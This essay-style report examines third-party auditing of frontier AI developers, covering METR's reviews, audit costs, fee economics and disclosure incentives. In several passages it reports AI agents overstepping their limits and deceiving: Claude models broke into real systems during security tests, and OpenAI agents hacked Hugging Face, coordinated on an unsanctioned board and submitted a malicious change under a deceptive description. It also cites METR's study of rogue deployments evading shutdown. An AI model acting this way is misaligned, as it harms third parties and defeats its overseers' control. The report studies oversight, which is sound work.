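METR's reviews of different sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report also varied greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

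METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026) summarises the public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation by AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

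Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", while the company had just said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. An audit that settled such a disagreement could affect what a developer's own policy requires it to do. This one is difficult to settle from outside because readers cannot see most of the evidence.

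Outsiders seem to have learned more from the study than Anthropic did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many people, including METR, were surprised by the result. He notes that six weeks earlier, the documentation for another Claude model had already included an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speedup.

An expert developer can also learn from preparing for an audit, whether or not the auditor finds anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic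 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Whether developers are the best testers of their own models

A model's test score depends on how well the tester draws out its abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A tester can do this by writing better instructions, giving the model tools, letting it make many attempts, or training it further on similar tasks. Developers have large advantages in elicitation. For example, OpenAI modified gpt-oss with the system it uses to train its reasoning models, and outsiders do not have that system.

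Developers also have models that nobody else can test. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but this argument fails when the company's internal models are included.

Auditors depend on developers for much of what they know. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance seen inside the company. An auditor that has to ask this is unlikely to be better than the developer at drawing out a model's best performance.

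Even so, outsiders have improved developers' elicitation. OpenAI had the better equipment for testing gpt-oss, but it adopted five of METR's suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR replied that the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if a tester spent enough, for example by having it answer 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. This was a gap in Anthropic's argument, although METR didn't think that completing such tasks would make Opus 4 dangerous.

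Several of the other mistakes had little to do with elicitation. Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, gave a doubtful account of its own training, and overlooked a set of transcripts. Finding them takes access to records and a willingness to ask basic questions that colleagues with the same assumptions may not think to ask.

Developers also have a stake in the result. A company that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a product or pay for stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to stop looking once the results are reassuring. Even an honest company can do this, because people usually check bad news more carefully than good news.

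The gpt-oss review suggests a sensible division of work in which the developer runs the experiments, and outsiders criticise the design and check how the developer interprets the results. The weakness of this arrangement is that the outsiders still rely on the developer to run the tests properly and report the results honestly.

### An audit procedure for less experienced firms

Many organisations that build or use AI have no team that could write a risk report. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a procedure that outside experts could use to assess such organisations. They call it assurance rather than auditing because they associate audits with punishment and want a process that helps firms improve.

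The procedure has four parts. A table shows who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding to build a system to monitoring it in use. The assessor interviews those people, using prepared questions for managers and users as well as engineers. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to compare the organisation's practices and the system's results with good practice, and a report template to turn the scores into recommendations.

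Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. They found that it needs to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

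This evidence is encouraging but thin. The procedure's designers ran both trials themselves, and they say larger and longer studies are still needed to establish its practical value. The trials had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the organisations would have found the same problems without help. Both systems were also very different from a frontier model.

Still, a standard set of questions probably suits an inexperienced firm better than an expert one. An inexperienced firm can learn from the first interview that it has never decided who monitors its system. METR's criticisms of Anthropic, by contrast, depended on a close reading of the company's argument and would be hard to put in a scoring guide.

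### Evidence from energy audits

The largest comparable body of evidence comes from energy audits of American factories. The US Department of Energy pays for university engineers to inspect small and medium-sized plants and recommend ways to save energy. The audit is free, but the plants must pay for any improvements. The programme is meant for plants without the staff to do the assessment themselves, so its clients resemble inexperienced developers.

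*Information Programs for Technology Adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed about 9,000 of these audits from 1981 to 2000, with almost 39,000 recommendations. Plants adopted about half of them. They were more likely to adopt a project if it cost less, saved more money each year or paid for itself sooner, and if energy prices were higher.

Upfront cost mattered about 40% more to the plants than annual savings did. Their choices implied that they wanted a project to pay for itself within one to two years, which is an annual return of 50% to 100%. A plant with this standard would turn down a $10,000 improvement that saved $4,000 a year, although most investors would welcome a 40% return.

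Free advice led to many improvements, but the plants declined half of the projects, including many that appeared profitable. Some refusals may have been sensible, since a visiting engineer can underestimate how much a project will disrupt production. But the plants would have kept the savings, whereas an AI developer has even less reason to pay for a repair that mainly protects other people. This strengthens the case for grants that cover repairs as well as audits.

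OpenAI also acted on half of the recommendations it received about gpt-oss, but the matching proportion is probably a coincidence. Its reviewers were proposing changes to an experiment, within limits OpenAI had set.

The energy study cannot show whether novices benefit more than experts. Its main statistical method compares different recommendations made to the same plant, so it shows which kinds of advice firms follow without showing which firms gain most. The study also has no comparison group of plants without audits, and some plants would have made the same improvements anyway.

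### What a study of AI developers would compare

A good study would recruit developers with strong and weak internal testing and randomly choose which to audit first. The rest would serve as the comparison group and receive audits later. Before seeing the auditor's report, each developer would write down its plans and the probability that its model was unsafe. Afterwards, researchers would record whether its estimate, its plans or the model had changed. They would separately ask customers or regulators how much more they trusted the developer, because an audit could affect their views even if the developer's stayed the same.

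To measure an audit's value, researchers would need to know whether each changed decision was right, as well as how many decisions changed. In the invented example used earlier, with a prior of 0.2, an audit changes about three times as many of the novice's decisions as the expert's (26% against 9%), but it is worth about 25 times as much to the novice. Researchers could check whether the changes were right by planting known faults in some of the models. Anthropic has run trials of this kind to see whether its auditors could detect faults, although METR thought the planted faults were too easy to find.

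The study would also need nearly 80 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 9%. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the study would have to include smaller firms or count each type of risk separately. Counting risks separately would also let researchers compare results within a company that is an expert on one risk and a novice on another.

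## What an audit costs and how its price is set

In the worked example, an audit is worth $4.6 million to a novice developer and $180,000 to an expert with its own test. Whether either buys it depends on the price. Public figures on the cost of frontier audits are scarce, partly because METR charges no fee and developers supply some of the most expensive resources for free. The main costs are staff, computing, secure access and the developer's own time.

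### Staff

METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled technical work when it compared the costs of human and AI researchers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Applying that rate to audits whose staffing is public gives a rough estimate of what they cost, though METR did not choose it for audits. The table assumes 40-hour weeks.

| Engagement | Staff and time | Staff cost at $150 an hour | Source for staffing |
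|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents | One person, three weeks | $18,000 | METR |
| Attack on OpenAI's monitoring system | Two people, three weeks | $36,000 | METR |
| Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI | Six people, four months | $624,000 | OpenAI |

These estimates are probably low because they leave out management, the time auditors spend developing tests, and staff pay during the weeks between engagements.

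A second estimate starts from an auditor's budget. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its main areas of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. By late November 2026, it had published at least ten assessments of companies' models, safety systems, risk reports or incidents. If it had spent the $5 million on ten assessments, each would have cost $500,000 on average. This is only a rough guide, because the assessments varied greatly in depth and METR later raised much more money than it had planned for.

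### Computing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the investigators back twice because of gaps in the data.

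The investigators used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits, and METR took no payment for the work. At $150 an hour, three people working on site for six days would cost $21,600, so the credits were worth more than 18 times the on-site labour. Even if the team spent another 30 days preparing and writing, the credits would make up about three quarters of the total.

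The $400,000 is what an ordinary customer would have paid for the credits. Supplying them probably cost OpenAI less, unless the investigation took computing capacity away from paying customers.

The bill was so large because the investigators, with little time and a huge number of transcripts, had AI models read most of them. The model they mainly used had played a minor part in the attack. According to Perrigo, the investigators warned that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Auditors can use computing to replace many hours of reading, but they still have to pay people to check the results.

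A fuller inquiry would cost far more. METR has reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost over $10 million. At the first investigation's daily rate, two months of computing would cost about $2.9 million, and 20 investigators at $150 an hour would add about $1 million. Most of the estimate would therefore have to pay for work that the first team did not do. That team could not run the main model behind the attack, and Goyal and colleagues note that it had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. New experiments on large models could plausibly account for much of the difference.

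### Secure access and the developer's time

Auditors who see secret information need secure equipment, and sometimes a room on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors also have to defend their own systems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

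The risk of a leak is a cost to the developer even if no leak occurs. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes extract training data or copy a model's abilities just by querying it, and deeper access may reveal more. If an audit carries a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $50 million, the expected cost is $500,000, roughly the average cost of a METR assessment.

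Developers' staff must also find documents, answer questions, set up accounts and decide what to redact. Ten employees who each spend a week on this cost $60,000 at METR's rate. Delaying a release may cost much more. A model that will earn $1 billion a year brings in about $19 million a week. If an audit delayed its release by a week, most of that income would be postponed rather than lost, but the developer would lose almost $1 million if competitors permanently captured 5% of it. The developer can avoid the delay by running the audit alongside its own tests.

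The auditor's invoice doesn't include any of these costs, so the developer still bears them even if a donor pays the whole invoice.

### How depth raises the cost

The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, AAL-1, as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

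| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | Matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, organisation and risks | Not yet feasible |
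| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Part of the extra cost comes from a wider scope. An audit of a whole company would cover misuse of its models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each risk, auditors would look at software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, and few people are expert in all of these. As a hypothetical example, if an AAL-1 audit takes three people six weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes ten people three months, labour costs at $150 an hour rise from $108,000 to $780,000.

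An audit also costs more when reviewers check the developer's claims instead of just reading them. Suppose a developer states that it did not train its model to make its written reasoning look harmless. A reviewer can read that statement in a minute, but to verify it, someone has to search the training records and understand them well enough to notice what is missing.

Deeper access also gives auditors more to interpret, which takes expert time. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

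Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A developer that releases six models a year and pays $500,000 to audit each one spends $3 million a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for whatever changes quickly, and occasional deep reviews for slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. This would avoid paying experts to repeat an entire audit after every update.

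### Trading access for queries and computing

An auditor can sometimes reach the same accuracy with different combinations of resources, so the cheapest audit depends on the price of each resource. In experiments on this question, Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors and measured computing by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the auditing network.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of auditing network |
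|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer that substitutes the answer to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

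The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next level added the model's numerical scores for possible answers, and each further level added one internal layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

For each combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues tried several designs of auditing network and kept the best result. They then drew curves connecting combinations that performed equally well. An auditor can substitute queries for access if many queries with little access lie on the same curve as few queries with more access, but not if extra queries never improve the result. Access was decisive for detecting substituted answers, so a larger query budget could not make up for having less of it in that task.

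An invented example shows how an exchange rate affects cost. Suppose an auditor can reach the same accuracy with 10,000 test runs from outside or 2,000 runs with internal access, and that internal access requires a $100,000 secure facility. If each run costs $20, the outside audit costs $200,000 and the inside one costs $140,000. If each run costs $2, the outside audit costs $20,000 and the inside one costs $104,000. Internal access is cheaper only when a run costs more than $12.50. Tests of AI agents on long tasks can be expensive to run, so internal access may save the most money there, if it does reduce the number of runs.

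A better auditing method could achieve the same accuracy with fewer resources than the measured curves show, but developing a method also takes resources. For the task of comparing groups, Goyal and colleagues trained their auditing networks on 1,155 models for which they already knew the right answer. An auditor could pay for such preparation once and reuse the result, which lowers the cost per audit for auditors with many clients.

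### What determines fees in financial auditing

Researchers have studied the fees of financial auditors for decades. In *The Pricing of Audit Services* (1980), Dan Simunic modelled an auditor's expected cost as

C = c × q + E(loss)

where c is the cost of a unit of audit work, q is the amount of work, and E(loss) is what the auditor expects to lose through lawsuits if the client's accounts turn out to be wrong. In a competitive market, the fee should be close to this cost, including a normal profit.

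Simunic tested the model on a survey of American public companies. Fees rose with a company's size, the number of its subsidiaries, and the share of its assets that were abroad or hard to value, such as inventory. He also compared the fees of the eight largest accounting firms, which dominated the market for large clients, with fees for small clients, where many auditors competed. He did not find evidence of monopoly pricing. A market with few auditors can therefore be competitive, although these eight firms were all established and could do much the same work.

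Later research largely supports the same explanation. In *Audit Fees* (2006), David Hay, Robert Knechel and Norman Wong combined the results of many studies and found that the client's size, complexity and risk consistently affect fees, and that size matters most. Well-known auditors also tend to charge more.

A client's own checking does not necessarily reduce the fee. In New Zealand, Hay, Knechel and Ling (2008) found that companies with internal auditing and stronger governance paid higher fees, perhaps because companies that care about accuracy buy more internal and external checking. This is consistent with an audit having low value to the expert in the worked example, because many companies have to buy a financial audit and choose only how much to spend, whereas an AI developer can often do without one.

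Simunic's model applies to AI audits with some changes. A company's revenue predicts the auditor's work less well, because a firm with 20 employees may have a model that needs the same biology tests as a large company's. The number of models and the range of risks probably matter more. Expected losses are also hard to estimate, because AI auditors have little history of lawsuits. If an audit requires $500,000 of work and carries a 2% chance of a $20 million judgment against the auditor, the expected cost is $900,000. For a riskier developer with a 5% chance, it is $1.5 million. An auditor that is liable for its mistakes would therefore charge careless developers more, even though they may need audits most.

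### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal very little

A certifier with no competitors can earn more by withholding information than by publishing it, as Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, sellers know the quality of their products but buyers do not. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and always follows that rule.

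Suppose that products are worth anything from $0 to $10 million, with every value equally likely. The certifier tests each product but publishes only whether the seller bought a certificate. If every seller buys one, and buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, buyers will pay $5 million for a certified product, which is the average value. Even the seller of the worst product will then pay almost $5 million for a certificate rather than go without one. The certifier collects almost $5 million from each seller, and buyers learn nothing about what any product is worth.

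If the certifier instead published the exact value of each product, sellers of poor products would have no reason to pay. Its most profitable fee would be $2.5 million, which only sellers of the better half of products would pay. It would earn $1.25 million per potential client, a quarter of what it earns by publishing only the certificate.

If some products do more harm than good, the average product may be so bad that buyers would refuse to pay for it. The certifier therefore reveals a little more, but only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything.

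The result depends on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified products. AI customers do not currently do this, since they use many models that no outsider has audited. The problem could become real if large customers, insurers or governments began to insist on a certificate that only one auditor could issue. Requiring detailed reports would help. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, which would prevent an auditor from selling a bare pass.

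### One price for novices and experts

Lizzeri's sellers want to convince other people. Pricing an audit is a different problem when a developer wants to learn about its own model, because how much the developer will pay depends on what it already knows.

Suppose there are equal numbers of novices, who value an audit at $4.6 million, and experts, who value it at $180,000. The only auditor spends $100,000 on each audit and has to charge everyone the same price.

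- At a price of $4.6 million, only novices buy. The auditor makes $4.5 million on each of them, or $2.25 million per potential client.
- At a price of $180,000, everybody buys. The auditor makes $80,000 per potential client.

The auditor therefore charges $4.6 million, and the experts go without an audit even though they value it at more than it costs to provide. The auditor would prefer the lower price only if fewer than about 2% of potential clients were novices.

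Competition would change this result. If several auditors offered equally good audits, the price would fall towards $100,000, and both groups would buy. But if an audit cost $500,000 to carry out, roughly the average for METR's assessments, only novices would buy one at a price that covered the cost. If it cost $10 million, neither group would buy, even though an audit of the novice is worth $17.2 million to society as a whole.

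Legally requiring developers to pass an audit before releasing a model could also raise the price. The expert's alternative to an audit would then be releasing no model, rather than relying on its internal test. In the worked example, both developers would release whenever the model passed the audit, so each would pay up to $6.6 million. Without the requirement, the expert would pay at most $180,000 and the novice at most $4.6 million. Under the requirement, a monopoly auditor could take nearly all the developer's expected profit from the model. A government that makes audits compulsory therefore needs several competing auditors, a limit on fees, or an auditor that does not seek profit.

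Nonprofit auditors such as METR and FAR.AI do not charge monopoly prices today. Monopoly pricing matters more for commercial auditors, especially if only a few can get access to frontier models.

### Different audits at different prices

If the auditor could tell experts from novices, it could charge each group what the audit is worth to that group. In the example, this would raise the auditor's profit by only $40,000 per potential client. Separate prices would also give novices a strong reason to pretend to be experts, so the auditor might have to inspect a developer's internal tests before quoting a price.

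In *The Design and Price of Information* (2018), Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin study a seller that cannot observe what buyers already believe. The seller can offer several sets of information at different prices and let buyers choose. They show that the most profitable menu always includes complete information and may also include a deliberately weakened version for buyers who would pay less. The weakened version has to be unattractive to buyers willing to pay the full price, which is easiest when the two groups would make opposite decisions without any information.

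The novice and the expert can be in that position. The novice would release its model without an audit. The expert's internal test flags its model 26% of the time, and the expert would then withhold the model. In that case an audit is worth about $690,000 to the expert, because a pass would allow it to release the model. If the internal test has passed the model, an audit is worth nothing to the expert, so its average value to the expert is $180,000.

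Suppose the auditor also sells a stricter audit, which passes a random third of the models that the full audit would pass. An expert with a flagged model values the stricter audit at about $230,000, because without an audit it would always withhold the model. The novice values it at only $200,000, because following its results would mean withholding many safe models that the novice would otherwise have released. If the stricter audit is priced at $230,000, the expert buys it and the novice still pays $4.6 million for the full one. The auditor's profit rises by about $17,000 per potential client.

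No serious auditor would discard passes at random, and doing so adds little profit. But an auditor could get a similar effect by selling a narrow audit with little detail alongside a thorough one. In the example, the weaker audit is cheaper to buy even though it costs the auditor just as much to perform. A customer or regulator who sees that two developers have both been audited would need to know which version each one bought.

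### A fixed fee for small and large developers

Much of the work in an audit stays the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. The auditor has to build the same tests, run them the same number of times and interpret the results. If auditors charge every developer the same fee, small developers pay a much larger share of their revenue than large ones do.

The table compares a fixed fee of $500,000 with a fee that rises with the square root of revenue, so a company with 100 times the revenue pays ten times as much. The second fee is hypothetical and represents an audit whose cost grows more slowly than the client's revenue. Both fees are $500,000 for a company with revenue of $100 million.

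| Annual revenue | Fixed fee as a share of revenue | Square-root fee | Square-root fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | $50,000 | 5% |
| $10 million | 5% | $158,000 | 1.6% |
| $100 million | 0.5% | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | $1.58 million | 0.16% |
| $10 billion | 0.005% | $5 million | 0.05% |

Even the sliding fee is 100 times as heavy a burden for the smallest company as for the largest. It may also not cover the cost of auditing the smallest companies in the table, and the auditor would then have to turn small clients away or make up the loss with fees from large ones.

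Measuring an audit's cost as a share of revenue understates the burden on companies with thin profits. A developer with revenue of $10 million and a profit margin of 5% makes $500,000 in profit a year, and a single audit at the fixed fee would take all of it. The audit also takes up staff time, and a company with 20 employees cannot easily spare ten of them for a week.

The fixed fee also deters smaller novices from buying an audit. An audit's value to a developer is proportional to the developer's stakes, so a novice with less than about 11% of the stakes in the worked example would not pay $500,000. If an unsafe release by that novice would still do $100 million of harm, the audit would be worth almost $18 million to society.

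## Why developers buy audits voluntarily or do without them

The expert developer in the worked example would not buy an audit at a price of $500,000, roughly the average for METR's assessments, because what it learned about its own model would be worth only $180,000. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have large internal testing teams, keep letting outside evaluators in. METR charges them nothing, but they still give up staff time and risk leaks and bad publicity. They may do this because they expect other people to treat an audited developer better.

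Hadfield and Freedman describe several rewards of this kind in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. A developer facing a lawsuit has a stronger defence if a licensed body has verified its model. Insurers can charge developers less for verified models, and companies and governments can refuse to buy unverified ones. Freedman co-founded Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's law on verification, so he is also an advocate for the idea.

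Government contracts are probably the easiest reward to price. Suppose a contract would earn a developer $2 million in profit, and an audit would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 50%. The audit is then worth $600,000, even if the developer learns nothing from it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that California now requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. An audit would be one way for companies to show that they have addressed these risks.

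Companies may also hope that voluntary audits will make binding rules seem unnecessary. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for regulation. But two of the companies that work most with outside evaluators have asked for binding rules. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported two auditing bills in California and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory third-party testing of models trained with computing power above a set threshold. A company that already undergoes audits has a commercial reason to want them required by law, because its rivals would then bear the same burden.

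### Why every developer might be expected to disclose

Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose ten developers have models worth $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million to a customer. Each developer can prove its model's value with a free test, and customers know this.

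- If nobody disclosed a result, customers would pay the average value, $5.5 million, for any of the models. The five developers whose models are worth $6 million or more would therefore disclose.
- The other five models are worth $3 million on average, so the developers with models worth $4 million and $5 million disclose too.
- The last three are worth $2 million on average. The developer with the $3 million model discloses, and then so does the one with the $2 million model.

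Every developer except the worst has a reason to disclose, so customers can infer that a developer that discloses nothing is the worst. If AI markets worked like this, governments would not need to require or subsidise audits for the customers' sake.

### When silence is not bad news

Unravelling stops early if the test is expensive. If it costs slightly more than $2 million, the five best developers still disclose, but the developer with the $5 million model would keep less than $3 million after paying for it. That developer does better by staying silent along with the four below it, which earns it $3 million and leaves customers unable to tell these five models apart.

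Small developers are less likely to disclose than large ones when an audit costs both the same. If all ten models were worth a tenth as much and an audit cost $500,000, even the best developer would not buy one. It would keep $500,000 after proving that its model was worth $1 million, but without proof customers would pay $550,000, the average value of the ten models.

The argument also does not hold if customers cannot tell a developer that failed an audit from one that never had one. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe, auditors never make mistakes, and developers publish only good results. What customers can infer when a developer publishes no result then depends on how common audits are.

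| Share of developers that get an audit | Chance that a model with no published audit is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

When few developers get audits, one that hides a failed audit looks almost the same as the rest. Low take-up is therefore hard to change, because a developer without an audit loses little until most of its rivals have one. A public register of every audit that begins would help, since customers could see which developers had started one and published nothing.

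Even customers who understand an audit may not care about everything it covers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the example of a rogue model that attacks another company's computers without harming its own developer or user. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to do this, so the developer has little to gain from proving it with an audit.

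### Customers who cannot read a certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies a market in which only some customers understand the evidence. Buyers struggle to judge the quality of a credence good, such as a mechanic's repair, even after using it. AI advice can be similar, because a false answer may look as convincing as a true one.

In their model, two companies each choose between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one. The reliable model is slower, costs more to run and needs an upfront investment. A company that offers it can buy certification, which is always truthful, and the two companies then set their prices. On average, customers think the reliable model is better by

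(λ₀ + ρx)v − ℓ

where v is the true benefit of reliability to each customer, ℓ is the cost of the slower service, λ₀ is the share of customers who would understand the evidence anyway, x is the amount of certification, and ρ is how effectively certification raises that share. Customers who don't understand the evidence still benefit from reliability if they choose the better model, but they won't pay extra for it.

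Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose reliability is worth $200 to each customer, the slower service costs them $20, and the reliable model costs $30 more per customer to run. At first, 30% of customers understand the evidence. (The other values are ρ = 0.5, a certification cost of $50x² per customer, and $100 for the strength of customers' other reasons to prefer one company.) The formulas in the paper then give these results:

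- A company that offered the reliable model against an ordinary rival would buy enough certification for 49% of customers to understand the evidence.
- It would do so only if developing the model cost less than about $10 per customer in the market.
- Society would gain from having one reliable model as long as development cost less than about $80 per customer.
- If development costs between about $15 and $80, the only stable outcome is that both companies offer the ordinary model.

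Zhang and colleagues call this last outcome a quality trap. If every customer understood the evidence, a company facing an ordinary rival would pay up to $62.50 per customer to develop the reliable model, about six times as much. Making audit reports easier to compare could therefore improve safety more than making them longer.

Legal liability works even if customers understand nothing. If the ordinary model exposed its developer to an extra $40 in expected damages per customer, the $10 limit would rise to about $27.

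The model also gives a reason to interpret low take-up cautiously. When both companies offer the reliable AI model, neither buys certification, because it would no longer win customers from the other. A lack of certificates could therefore mean that all the AI models are reliable or that none are. But the model leaves out harm to outsiders, and its customers don't draw conclusions from a company's silence as they do in the unravelling argument.

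### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many people use AI through a company that has bought access to a developer's model, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer supplies several such companies that compete with each other. In this market, only the companies pay for accidents, such as when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

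The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each company over the fee for using the model. The companies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as safety training data grows, but each further reduction takes more data than the last.

The developer gains from safety only through the fees it can charge. Suppose ten travel agencies would each save $100,000 from a safety improvement that costs the developer $600,000. If bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it would earn only $500,000 from the improvement, so it doesn't make it, even though the developer and agencies together would gain $400,000. The agencies would be willing to cover the $100,000 shortfall together, but each bargains alone. With 20 agencies, the developer would earn $1 million and make the improvement.

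Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the companies that use a developer's model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the developer may invest too little. A developer that invests too little would also pay too little for an audit that helped it find faults, because its customers would keep part of the benefit.

In Tsoy's model, regulators could close the gap in several ways. Requiring a minimum level of safety, with audits to enforce it, never lowers total investment, but a very strict requirement could drive the developer out of the market. Fines raise investment but reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, but somebody has to fund them. These results assume perfect enforcement, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks, the main concern of frontier audits. Where a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the supply chain, the developer's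 fees would reflect even less of the benefit of preventing it.

### Who has agreed to outside assessment

The largest voluntary exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

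Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In return, METR offered terms that limited their exposure:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned this in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
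- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report.

The last term makes METR more independent, since it had previously needed companies' approval to publish some of its evaluations. But letting companies leave silently removes the pressure that drives unravelling. If a fifth company had joined, received a worrying private report and left, customers could not have told it from a company that METR never approached. Without comparisons, a company also could not use the report to show that it was safer than its rivals.

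METR openly explained these terms by saying that it depends on good working relationships with the companies. A stricter auditor might have had no participants. The terms seem reasonable for a pilot but would be a poor basis for a permanent system.

Many other developers have had less outside testing, at least in public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Magic and G42. In November 2026, METR named the first five as past partners in trial risk assessments, but not the other four. Amazon, however, is not in the Frontier Risk Report.

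This is weak evidence about any one company. A company missing from METR's list may have declined an invitation or never received one. It may also have hired another auditor or worked with a government institute.

Some testing doesn't need the developer's agreement. In late 2025, METR evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Outsiders can test such a model as much as they like, but they cannot see the developer's training records or internal test results unless the developer shares them.

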